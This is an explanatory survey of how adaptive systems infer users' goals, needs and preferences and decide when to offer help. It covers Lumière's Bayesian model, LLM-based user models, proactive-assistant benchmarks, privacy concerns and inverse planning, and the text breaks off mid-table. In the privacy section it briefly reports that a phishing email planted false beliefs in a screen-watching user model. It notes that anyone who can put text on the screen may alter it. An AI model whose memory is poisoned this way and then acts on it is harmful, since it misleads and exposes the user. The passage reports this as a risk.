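# How adaptive systems infer a user's hidden state and preferences, and decide when to act

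## What a user model is and what it is for

A user model is a computer system's representation of the person using it. It may hold estimates of what that person is trying to do, how much they know and what they like, and how uncertain each estimate is. Brusilovsky and Millán (2007), in *User Models for Adaptive Hypermedia and Adaptive Educational Systems*, call it a distinctive feature of adaptive systems because it lets a system behave differently for different people. They describe two older lines of work behind it. Search and filtering systems kept a profile of each user's interests, typically as weighted keywords. Tutoring programs kept a student model, which recorded how much of an expert's knowledge of the subject a learner had.

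*Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2008) surveys ten functions that user models can serve. An email program can learn how a person files messages and propose a folder for the next one, and a shop can recommend products based on past purchases. A telephone service for bus passengers in Kyoto estimated from each utterance how skilled, knowledgeable and hurried the caller was, and adjusted its explanations to match. In a test with 20 people, callers finished sooner and were more satisfied than with a version that treated all callers alike. But Jameson also notes that some tutoring systems work well without any model of the learner, and Brusilovsky and Millán found very few successes among the many attempts to adapt teaching to a student's "learning style".

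Jameson calls a system *adaptable* if people tailor it themselves, for instance by choosing which items appear in a menu, and *user-adaptive* if it changes its behaviour based on what it learns or infers about the individual. Adaptable designs can work better when people know what they want. Jameson describes a field study in which McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002) gave experienced users of Word 2000 a version with menus they could edit. After several weeks, most of them preferred it to the standard version, which hid rarely used items automatically.

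Inference is more useful where users cannot supply the answer or will not keep supplying it. Few people know what delay they need before a held key starts repeating, and for some users the best setting changes from day to day. Lilsys, a prototype, estimated whether someone was free to talk from cues such as movement, speech and an open door. It also had a timer switch that let users signal they would be unavailable, but they almost never used it. Jameson concludes that automatic adaptation is especially promising for changing mental states, because people are rarely willing or able to keep reporting them.

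Researchers disagree about what counts as an adaptive system. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, call a system adaptive only if its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, changes with use. By that definition, a neural network frozen after training is only reactive, however closely it responds to what the user has just done. Jameson's broader definition would include a frozen network that draws inferences about its user. The broader definition is more practical here because a system with a fixed policy can still infer a lot about its user.

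### A spreadsheet user stops typing

Suppose someone working in a spreadsheet looks through three menus without choosing anything, then stops typing. They may need help finding a command, they may be thinking about the figures, or they may have turned away from the screen because a colleague walked in. The program records the same menu activity and pause in typing in all three cases.

The example comes from Lumière, a 1990s Microsoft Research project on automated help for software users. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that offered help after a user had searched several menus, selected the entire sheet and paused. In the model, a person who would welcome help is more likely to pause, but so is a person distracted by something unrelated to the task. A recent search through several menus helps distinguish the two, since a ringing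 telephone would explain the pause but not the search. A hard task makes it more likely that the user needs help, and it may also affect how easily the user gets distracted.

### What is hidden, and how fast it changes

The pause in the example could have several kinds of cause. The table lists the main kinds of hidden state, assuming the user wants to make a chart.

| Hidden state | What it is | In the example | How fast it changes |
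|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The task or subtask the user is working on | To make a chart | Often several times in a session |
| Need | Information or an action that would save time or effort in reaching the goal | To learn which menu holds the chart command | With the goal, and with each thing the user finds out |
| Attention | What the user is focused on, and how deeply | The sheet, or the colleague at the door | Within seconds or minutes |
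| Belief | What the user takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | That the chart command is in the formatting menu | Whenever the user learns otherwise |
| Skill | What the user knows how to do | Whether they have made charts before | Within a session, and over months |
| Lasting preference | What the user generally favours | Searching alone over reading advice | Usually over months or longer |

Horvitz and colleagues distinguish a user's goals from their needs. The distinction matters in practice because a program may correctly recognise that the user is making a chart and still offer useless advice, if this user has made hundreds of charts and is only deciding on a title. A user's false beliefs can also mislead the program, since someone who thoroughly searches the wrong menu may look incompetent when they are acting sensibly on a false assumption. Designers of tutoring systems tried to capture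 such cases with "bug models", which list both the right and wrong rules a student might be applying. Brusilovsky and Millán report that these models are much harder to build than plain records of what a student knows, and have had limited practical use.

The user's goal changes most often of all these features. Brusilovsky (1996), in *Methods and techniques of adaptive hypermedia*, observed that it almost always differs from one session to the next, though he separated low-level goals from more stable high-level ones. A student may move from one exercise to another within the hour while still aiming to learn the subject. Knowledge can grow through learning and shrink through forgetting, even within a session. Personality and habits of thought change only over a long period, if at all. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that even higher-level goals can shift considerably over months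 of use, and that most methods for modelling the users of language models still assume fixed preferences.

One study counts against treating a user as a fixed type. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users, about three per person, each from a different context. It attributed 74% of the variation to differences within the same person across contexts and 26% to differences between people. The exact proportions may not carry over to people using a spreadsheet, because three contexts are a small sample of anyone's life and psychological profiles are different from goals and needs.

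One response is to keep two records that change at different speeds. The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) represents each user by two lists of numbers, which it learns from feedback. It never resets the long-term list, which should come to reflect stable preferences such as language or level of detail. The short-term list starts from zero in every session, and older signals in it gradually lose weight. Keeping two lists does not settle which one a new piece of evidence belongs in. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user exploring a new hobby, whose questions may reflect a passing curiosity or the start of a lasting interest.

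Preferences are also hard to infer because what people do may differ from what they say they want. The same work describes a learner who says they want to learn the subject but keeps asking for direct answers, which suggests a preference for answers. Brusilovsky thought in 1996 that a system could not deduce preferences at all, and that users had to reveal them directly or through simple feedback. If choices count as feedback, the two positions are closer than they seem, but someone must still decide what a choice is evidence of.

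### The loop from activity to action

Brusilovsky depicted an adaptive system as a loop in which the system collects data about the user, builds or updates the user model, and adapts its behaviour to that model. Gori and colleagues add the user's side and divide each round into four steps. The user looks at the screen and revises what they think, then acts. The assistant observes the result and updates its estimates, then acts, which changes what the user sees next. From the second round on, the user's activity is partly a response to the system. If a help window opens and the user begins clicking in it, the clicks may mean that the system was right to offer help, or only that the window got in the way.

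The updating step usually rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the hidden state, such as "this user needs help", and *e* is the observed activity. P(*h*), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the system observes the activity. P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of the activity if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by P(*e*), the overall probability of the activity, makes the probabilities of all the competing hypotheses add up to one. The result, P(*h* | *e*), is the posterior.

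Evidence changes the posterior when some hypotheses predict it better than others. If people who need help, people who are thinking and people who are distracted all paused equally often, a pause would not help the system distinguish between them. The menu search is more informative because people who cannot find a command search menus more often. The posterior also depends on the prior, which should differ between a beginner and an accountant with twenty years of spreadsheet experience. The inference relies on the behaviour model, P(*e* | *h*), which is an assumption about how people in a given state act. Someone who browses menus out of curiosity does not fit this assumption, and Bayes' rule will then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

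A posterior does not yet say what to do. For that the system needs a utility, a number *u*(*a*, *h*) for how good it is for the user if the system takes action *a* while hypothesis *h* is true. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability:

$$EU(a \mid e) = \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,u(a, h)$$

The system then picks the action with the highest expected utility, with doing nothing as one of the options. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) states that a system should offer unrequested help only when acting has a greater expected value for the user than not acting. In the spreadsheet, opening a help window helps a lot if the user is stuck but does harm if the user is thinking. The utilities of these outcomes determine how probable it must be that the user needs help before opening the window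 is the better choice.

The utilities vary with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm the more deeply the user is absorbed in something else, and that failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. The user's attention therefore matters both as a possible explanation of the pause and as a factor in how harmful it would be to interrupt. Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's rewards, but acknowledge that the assistant usually cannot observe those rewards directly. In practice, the system often relies on a designer's estimate or a setting the user has chosen, so errors in the utilities can lead to a bad decision even when the inference about the user was right.

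A choice of this kind is one step in a longer interaction. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) mathematically models acting over many steps when the system cannot see the whole state of the world. Its solution is a policy that maximizes the average total reward over the interaction, so an action can be worth taking for the information it later provides.

### Acting early or waiting

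In the example, every second after the pause brings some evidence. If typing resumes, the user was probably thinking. If the pointer goes back to the menus, the case for help becomes stronger, and a very long pause suggests that the user has left. Meanwhile, help becomes less useful because the user may find the command, settle for a clumsy workaround or give up. Horvitz notes that a service can distract users if it arrives before they are ready for it, and is worth less if it arrives late. A system that acts at once avoids the delay, but it acts on the weakest evidence it will have and may pursue a goal the user doesn't have. Waiting does not guarantee a better estimate either, because the user may have moved on to something else by the time the program is fairly sure that they wanted a chart.

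The expected-utility rule handles this poorly when applied to one moment at a time. Gori and colleagues call Horvitz's approach myopic because it counts only an action's immediate benefits and drawbacks and leaves out how a question might help several steps later. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of systems that act without a request, makes a similar point about silence. It describes waiting as having option value, meaning that keeping a choice open is useful while more evidence may still arrive, and argues that staying silent must be a real alternative to acting.

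Current designs build the trade-off into their objective. *PASK* (2026) scores an assistant by the value of its help minus a weighted penalty for interrupting, summed over time. At each step the system chooses between silence, a quick explanation that typically arrives in under a second, and fuller assistance that draws on its memory of the user. The weight on interruptions largely determines how often the assistant speaks up, and the system can't work out that weight by inferring the user's present goal. There is also little evidence yet on how well these systems decide when to act in ordinary use. *Proactive Service Agents* found that the studies it reviewed relied mostly on constructed samples, replayed data and short simulations, and it recommends that future studies measure how much better off users are, over time, than if the system had stayed silent.

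## From clicks and pauses to a probability that the user needs help

Lumière/Excel, the prototype behind the example of the paused spreadsheet user, used the clicks and keystrokes of an Excel session to estimate the probability of each of about 40 problems the user might have. It also estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. The project began in 1993, and Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, dates the first prototype to late that year. Before building the models, the team checked how well people could make the same judgments.

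### What hidden experts could guess

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Horvitz and colleagues gave spreadsheet tasks to Excel users of varying skill and told them an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who saw a copy of the user's screen but did not know the tasks. Their typed suggestions appeared on a second monitor next to the user. The researchers filmed both users and experts thinking aloud.

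The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure of the goal and of how much a piece of help would be worth, and sometimes recognised a goal suddenly after a period of confusion. Wrong advice could distract users from their task. Although users knew the system was experimental, they read its suggestions carefully and often tried out the features it mentioned, even irrelevant ones. The experts saw them doing this, took it as a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more advice of the same kind.

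In Bayesian terms, the mistake is to treat each click as evidence of the user's goal without accounting for the effect of earlier advice, so the observer grows more confident with every click. Before any advice appears, a user who opens the chart dialog probably wants a chart. Once a message has suggested inserting a chart, many users will open the dialog whatever their goal, so the same click is much weaker evidence. Over time the experts learned to advise less readily, to use conditional wording ("if you are trying to do x") and to break advice into small steps. Horvitz and colleagues explain how false confirmation arises, but they give no counts of correct guesses or lost time, so their study can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

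The study also produced a list of clues that a user might need help. Users who were looking for something opened several menus, scrolled through text or clicked on parts of the screen that did nothing. Some lingered on one object, or stopped suddenly after a burst of activity. Others undid what they had just done, closed a dialog box without using it, or took a long route when there was an obvious shortcut. The experts also used the content of the spreadsheet, but the first Lumière systems mostly did not. They could detect that someone had selected a column but had no information about what the figures in it meant.

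### Turning events into evidence

With help from the Excel developers, the researchers obtained special versions of Excel that, unlike ordinary ones, reported some mouse and keyboard actions, menu visits, the opening and closing of dialog boxes, and the selection of cells, charts and other objects. A single event means little, since almost every task involves opening a menu. The team therefore created the Lumière Events Language, which let designers define a "modeled event" as a pattern of these atomic events over time.

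| Operator | What it detects | Possible use in the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | How often an event occurs within a set time or number of commands | Four menu visits in 20 seconds |
| Oneof | At least one event from a set | A save, whether by icon or keyboard |
| All | Every event in a set, in any order | Visits to the insert, format and tools menus |
| Seq | Events in a given order | Selecting the sheet, then opening a menu |
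| TightSeq | Events in a given order with nothing in between | Opening a dialog box and closing it at once |
| Dwell | No action for at least a set time | The pause |

Designers could combine existing events into new ones, such as a pause after a scroll, and the team gave some of these names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The language could also scale time to how quickly each user issued commands, because a ten-second gap means less from a slow typist than from a fast one.

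Lumière then used the modeled events as variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow marks a direct influence, together with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that influence it. Experts supplied these probabilities by judging how often people in a given state behave in a given way, whereas the methods in the next section derive them from an assumption that users plan. Lumière recalculated the probability that the user wanted help at regular intervals or when certain events occurred, and opened a small help window if it passed a threshold the user could set.

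### Working the example

Suppose that one spreadsheet user in ten needs help at a given moment, so the prior is 0.1. A recent search through several menus has a probability of 0.6 if the user needs help and 0.1 if not. A pause has a probability of 0.5 if the user needs help and 0.2 if not. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one a simple network would perform:

$$P(\text{help} \mid \text{search, pause}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.030}{0.048} = 0.625$$

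Each clue's effect is easier to see in odds. The odds that the user needs help start at 1 to 9. The search is six times as likely if the user needs help as if they don't, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a probability of 0.40. The pause is two and a half times as likely, so it raises the odds to 15 to 9, or a probability of 0.625.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the clues are independent once we know whether the user needs help. People who need help must be as likely to pause whether or not they have just searched the menus, and the same must be true of people who don't need help. This may well be false, since anyone who opens several menus might stop afterwards to think about what was in them. The pause would then follow the search in both groups and add no new evidence. Multiplying by 2.5 would count the search twice, so the probability should stay at 0.40.

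Real cases will often lie in between. If a pause after a search is one and a half times as likely when the user needs help, the odds become 9 to 9 and the probability 0.50. The error from treating clues as independent grows with the number of clues. Suppose the program also detects scrolling, clicks on inactive parts of the screen and an abandoned dialog box, and treats these and the pause as four independent clues, each with a ratio of 2.5. The probability rises to 0.96. If all four were by-products of the same search, the right answer would still be 0.40.

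A designer can correct this by drawing an arrow from the search to the pause and estimating how likely a pause is with and without a search. But each extra yes-or-no influence doubles the number of probabilities to estimate, so designers have a reason to leave arrows out. The network fragment Horvitz and colleagues describe has no arrow between the menu search and the pause.

### Old evidence, skill and the words of a query

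A menu search from five minutes ago should count for less than one from five seconds ago. For selected clues, Lumière's experts set a horizon during which the evidence kept its full weight, and a rate at which it faded afterwards. As it faded, the probabilities moved gradually from their values for a clue just seen to their values for a clue not seen. In the example, these are 0.6 and 0.1 for a menu search, and 0.4 and 0.9 for no search. If the half-life is ten user actions, both probabilities reach 0.5 after ten actions, and the search no longer favours either hypothesis. Leaving the pause aside, the probability of needing help has then fallen from 0.40 back to 0.10. Much later it settles near 0.05, because the lack of a recent search is mild evidence that the user is managing.

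This was a shortcut. A fuller model would represent the user's goal at each moment and the chance that it changes from one moment to the next. Horvitz and colleagues considered such models, but these are harder to specify and compute.

The skill profile affected the prior probability that the user needed help. Users could state their level of expertise, and the program kept a record between sessions of which help topics they had read and which tasks that indicated expertise they had completed. If the profile lowers the prior from 0.1 to 0.02 for an experienced accountant, the same search and pause give a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.625. For a beginner with a prior of 0.3, they give 0.87.

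When a user typed a question, the system used its words as further evidence. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes the method. Excel's help index contained the word "chart" but not "graph", so people who asked about graphs found nothing. The new method used about 600 terms and estimates of how likely each was to appear in a question about each problem. For each problem, the program multiplied the prior by the probability that each term in the question would appear and the probability that each missing term would be absent, given that problem. If the experts had not linked a term to a problem, the program used a small default value so that one unexpected word could not rule the problem out.

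This method also treated words as independent, and Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledged that ignoring word order and the relations between words could lose a lot of information. They merged "delete", "erase" and "get rid of" into a single item, mainly to save the experts work, but this also stopped a wordy question from counting the same idea several times. They treated "this chart" and "a chart" as separate clues, since the first usually refers to an existing chart and the second to one the user wants to make. Lumière then combined the results from words and actions by weighted multiplication. Horvitz and colleagues do not give the weights, which matter because both sets of probabilities may already contain the prior, in which case an unweighted product would count it twice.

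The query method went into Microsoft Office in 1995, and a reduced version of Lumière followed as the Office Assistant in 1997. For Word alone, the 1995 model had over 1,000 topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 links. A full-time specialist completed about 40 topics a week, so 1,000 topics took one person roughly half a year. Heckerman and Horvitz thought this work worthwhile only because millions of people used the product. In user studies, a good answer appeared among the top five for about 75% of queries when users could try up to three wordings. A network of this kind could recognise only problems that someone had listed in advance.

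### Models that describe the user in sentences

Large language models remove the need for a preset list of things to infer about the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, called a general user model (GUM), that records whatever is on the screen and writes statements about the user in plain English. One statement, which it gave a confidence of 0.5, was that the paper's first author was struggling with the technical evaluation of GUMs.

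When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot, and a model that handles images turns it into a text description. A filter checks the description for private material. A language model then explains what the activity suggests about the user, writes one or more propositions, and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly it will go out of date. The program searches its store for related propositions, and the language model revises them using the new ones. The out-of-date score affects only the search, so an old proposition keeps its confidence score but becomes less likely to turn up.

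These scores don't come from a table of probabilities, and the double-counting problem remains in a less visible form. Shaikh and colleagues give an example with two propositions, each with a confidence of 6. One is that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and the other is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition, that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, has a confidence of 10. The higher confidence may be reasonable if the two events were unrelated, but not if the user came across one good recipe and passed it on. A designer can see a missing arrow in a Bayesian network and add it, but in a GUM any judgement about independence happens inside the language model, and it may not happen at all.

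To test accuracy, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people, mostly from a university, feed their last 200 emails into a GUM and assess a sample of its propositions. Participants judged 76% of the propositions true, including all those with the highest confidence. Versions without the search or revision steps were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, but in direct comparisons people preferred the full version's propositions.

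The study evaluated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and giving 50% to everything scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without the search step. This was only slightly better than giving every proposition 76%, the overall success rate, which would have scored 0.18. Most of the error came from confidence that was too low, partly because the system was prompted to rate conservatively how much evidence supports a proposition, which is not the same as the probability that it is true.

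In a second study, five people used Gumbo, an assistant built on a GUM, for five days while it recorded their screens. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions true, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call the model calibrated and say that it again errs on the side of caution. The score does not support calling it calibrated, since lower scores are better and assigning 50% to every proposition would score 0.25. Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence because an overconfident model may act on a preference the user does not have. But a program that compares expected utilities will stay silent too often if its probabilities are too low.

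Many of the true propositions were also easy to infer, such as the user's employer or field of research. A system can get these right and still misjudge whether someone wants help now. Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and one participant received a detailed moving plan that accounted for her roommate, budget and moving date. Poorer suggestions often came when the user was finishing the task or had already finished it.

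### Testing the decision to help

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a user needs help. It uses more than 500 hours of screen recordings, mostly from students, and treats the moments when people turned to an AI tool as the moments when they needed help. The models had to distinguish these from similar moments when people did not turn to one. Given only instructions, they were right 52% to 64% of the time. They recognised 81% to 97% of the moments of need, but only because they also proposed help at a large share of the other moments.

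Such a signal is weak evidence when need is rare. The most accurate of these models, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged 81% of the moments of need and, as its other scores imply, about 52% of the rest. In the running example, where the prior is 0.1, a flag from a model with these rates raises the probability of need only to about 0.15. The rate of false alarms would probably be lower in ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult comparison moments. Newer models may also do better. Training a small Llama model on 741 examples from real recordings raised its score from 57% to 74%, while the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62%.

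*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, Coco, that learns from the individual user's reactions. Its "Observer Agent" processes screenshots and recent actions, adds to a store of GUM-style propositions, and outputs a yes or no on whether to offer help. A decision to offer help counts as right if the user accepts the offer and wrong if the user rejects it. A program that learned only from these reactions could avoid mistakes by never offering anything, so Coco also searches past activity for missed chances to help, such as repetitive work or a later request to a chatbot. It uses all these cases to adjust either the model's weights or a list of written rules in its instructions.

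Shao and colleagues first tested this on a benchmark in which a language model played four kinds of user, from one who hands over as much work as possible to one who mainly wants to learn. They report F1, which combines the share of offers that the user wanted with the share of needs that the system met, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before adaptation, three models scored only 0.12 to 0.19 because they hardly ever offered help. Tang and colleagues found the opposite error. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Coco's prompt calls for a yes only when the benefit clearly outweighs the interruption. After adaptation, the best scores were 0.35 to 0.48, but false alarms also rose. For the best-scoring model, they rose from 5% to 25% of the moments when the user wanted no help.

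These gains look smaller when compared with a program that offers help at every moment. On the same test data, that program would have an average F1 of 0.44, higher than two of the three adapted models. But it would be right at only 35% of moments, against 78% for the best-scoring adapted model, so the adapted models had learned something about when not to offer help. Most of the best-scoring model's improvement came from the two simulated users who wanted the most help. Adaptation made almost no difference for the simulated user who wanted to learn.

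Ten people then used Coco at work for a week, and the average F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of them received no suggestion they found helpful. By the second day, an author's own copy of Coco had a rule that a visible "TODO" was a good moment to help. By the fifth, it had learned that help was welcome when the author was filling in a TODO but not when the author was reading through the whole document.

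The weekly figures come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, dismissals and direct requests for help. Shao and colleagues point out that these leave out anyone who wanted help but did not ask. The study also had no comparison group using a version that did not adapt, so some of the rise may come from people getting used to the assistant. Users may follow a suggestion just because it is there, so Coco, which learns from whether people take up its offers, could receive the same false confirmation that misled the hidden experts. Lumière's probability could be checked for calibration by comparing it with how often users turned out to want help, but a yes-or-no output can't be checked this way.

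### The privacy cost of continuous observation

All of these systems improve with more data about the user, and a screen shows far more than Lumière's menu events did. The GUM filter uses the model's existing propositions to estimate what the user would be willing to share. In the email study, participants still flagged 7 of 180 propositions as privacy violations. One person was surprised to find friends mentioned by name. Another found that the model had inferred false propositions about their interests from a phishing email and assigned them fairly high confidence. So anyone who can put text on a person's screen may be able to alter the model of that person.

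The filter could also misclassify private information. It allowed sensitive topics to be stored because one participant had discussed them with other people, but that participant wanted a stricter standard for the software. Another participant said that without knowing and trusting the researcher, "I would never install this thing." All five participants in the screen study knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so it is hard to say how the public would react. Some participants eventually forgot that the program was running.

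Keeping the data on the user's own machine reduces the risk. In the week-long study, Coco's Observer Agent ran on a single graphics card, and the researchers collected only the counts of ratings, dismissals and requests. But Coco uses larger models in the cloud to carry out tasks, and each task can send information about the user off the device. Data stored locally can also be exposed. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, nearly launched in 2024 with an unencrypted database that any program on the computer could read. After Microsoft rebuilt it, a researcher accessed the data again with an ordinary Windows login, though Microsoft says this is not a security bypass.

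Another option is to record less. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that Microsoft is testing an app that stores only what the user chooses to save. This avoids most of the exposure, but users wouldn't choose to save their pauses or failed menu searches, so the app would lack the evidence that someone is stuck.

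## Inferring goals and preferences from the user's choices

Lumière's experts had to judge, for each clue, how often people in a given state behave in a given way. Inverse planning replaces most of those judgements with the single assumption that the user is trying to reach a goal and tends to choose actions that help. *Who Knows What* (2026) traces the approach to work by Baker and colleagues from 2009 onwards, which related people's actions to their beliefs, desires and perceptions.

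The system first lists the goals a user might have. For each goal, it works out how useful each available action would be, as if it were planning on the user's behalf, and converts these values into the probability that the user will take each one. When the user acts, the system uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that made the action likely.

### How reliably people choose well

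People do not always take the best action, and a model that assumed they did would rule out the right goal after a single slip. The usual remedy is to treat the user as Boltzmann-rational, so that better actions are more likely than worse ones:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a,g))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(a',g))}$$

*Q*(*a*, *g*) is the value of action *a* to someone with goal *g*, including what the action makes possible later. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the user picks the better action. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) uses a version of this rule. A user with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with infinite β always chooses the best action. Between these extremes, the more value a mistake loses, the less often the user makes it.

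Suppose the spreadsheet user wants either to make a chart or to format some cells, and the two goals are equally likely. The chart command is in the Insert menu and the formatting commands are in the Format menu. Opening the right menu is worth 1 and opening the wrong one is worth 0. The user opens the Insert menu.

| β | P(Insert) if the goal is a chart | P(Insert) if the goal is formatting | Probability of a chart after one visit | After two visits |
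|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The same click carries no information at β = 0 and is nearly conclusive at β = 3. If a designer sets β to 3 for users who behave as if it were 1, the program will be 95% sure after one click but right only 73% of the time. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the value, so the program cannot tell from such choices whether a user is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

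The formula sums over every action the user might have taken, so someone has to list those actions. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests of inverse planning skip this step. In its approach, a language model proposes a few alternatives that fit the situation, and a separate component estimates what each would involve for the person.

### From goals to preferences

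Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from a list of goals to a reward function, which scores each action in each state by how good it is for the user. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the earliest methods looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work has instead assumed that behaviour is Boltzmann-rational.

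In the spreadsheet, the reward function might give one weight to saving time and another to working things out alone. A user who spends a minute searching the menus when a tip would take ten seconds to read seems to value working things out alone more than the fifty seconds the tip would save. A program that had only learned to imitate this user would search the same menus, but one that had inferred the reward function could look for a better way to meet the same preferences, even in a redesigned version of the software.

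But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial one, which fits any observed behaviour perfectly:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is how often the person takes action *a* in state *s*. If we set β to 1 and put these rewards into the Boltzmann formula, we get the original frequencies back. The frequencies add up to one in every state, so no state offers better prospects than another and planning ahead makes no difference. This reward function only restates the person's habits as preferences. Another reward function may fit choices from the old menus equally well but predict quite different choices from new ones. Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices, and they often assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions.

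The user who ignored the ten-second tip may not have known about it. Someone new to the software may also choose badly at first and improve with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this second case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove that an observer can recover the preferences of certain kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible for others.

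### Users who act on false beliefs

Now suppose the user opens the Format menu three times and closes it each time without choosing anything. With β = 3, the two-goal model puts the probability that they want a chart at about 1 in 8,000. But they may want a chart and wrongly believe that the command is in the Format menu. If we assign a prior of 0.1 to this hypothesis, 0.4 to wanting a chart and knowing where to find the command, and 0.5 to wanting to format cells, the probability that they want a chart is about 1 in 6. A fuller model would raise it further, since someone looking for a formatting command would probably have found one.

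*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users whose false beliefs come from forgetting. These users act sensibly on what they remember, like someone who looks for a phone in several wrong places. In the test, a simulated user moves through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the user earns a reward for reaching the arm that has the same object. The reward is larger if the user arrives sooner. At every step, each memory of seeing the object has a probability θ of disappearing.

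The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 values of θ. With perfect memory, the user glances into the room and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, the user looks at the object several times before leaving. At θ = 0.7, the user often forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, looking is useless, so the user guesses. A system that assumed perfect memory might wrongly infer from the return visits that the user likes the bottom room.

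The system infers θ by keeping a set of guesses about it. For each guess, it also keeps a set of possibilities for what the user now remembers, and works out what the user would believe and do in each case. It then gives more weight to the guesses that made the user's actual move likely. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible history of remembering and forgetting, and the number of histories quickly becomes unmanageable.

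The average error in θ fell by 90% by step 45 and was about 0.009 after 100 steps. In one run where the true θ was 0.4, the estimate stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because the two values lead to similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left users with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

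All of these users were simulated with the same memory model that the system used for inference, and the system also knew how the maze worked. The experiment therefore shows that the system can recover the parameter when its model is right. Real forgetting is probably more complicated, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

### MindZero

Planning separately for every hypothesis is slow, and a home or office has too many possible goals to list. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal and compare the predictions with what the person did. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to do the whole inference in one pass.

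The model receives a record of what the person has done so far, *a*, in the situations they were in, *s*. It outputs several hypotheses about their goals or beliefs, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ that add up to one. Its training reward is

$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i, s)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum is large when the model gives high probability to hypotheses that are plausible in themselves and make the person's actions likely. The entropy term is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly.

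The worked example in the previous section shows why the reward needs both parts. The prior times the likelihood was 0.030 for a user who needs help and 0.018 for one who doesn't. A model that put all its probability on the user needing help would score −3.51. The Bayesian answer, 0.625 and 0.375, scores −3.04, the maximum for these two hypotheses. Without the entropy term, the all-or-nothing answer would score higher than the Bayesian one. For any set of distinct listed hypotheses, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the posterior over them.

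MindZero is trained without labels for what the person wanted. In a simple grid world, a planning program estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each possible goal. In a simulated household, a much larger language model estimates these likelihoods and also how probable each goal was before any actions were observed. This prior counts against overly broad hypotheses, such as that someone wants every object in the kitchen, which would explain almost any movement. But the planner and the larger model each contain assumptions about how people act, and MindZero learns those assumptions.

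Zhang and colleagues tested several small models before and after training. Each row of the table shows the best MindZero version and the same model before training. Speed-up is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one.

| Test | Before training | MindZero | Best larger system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
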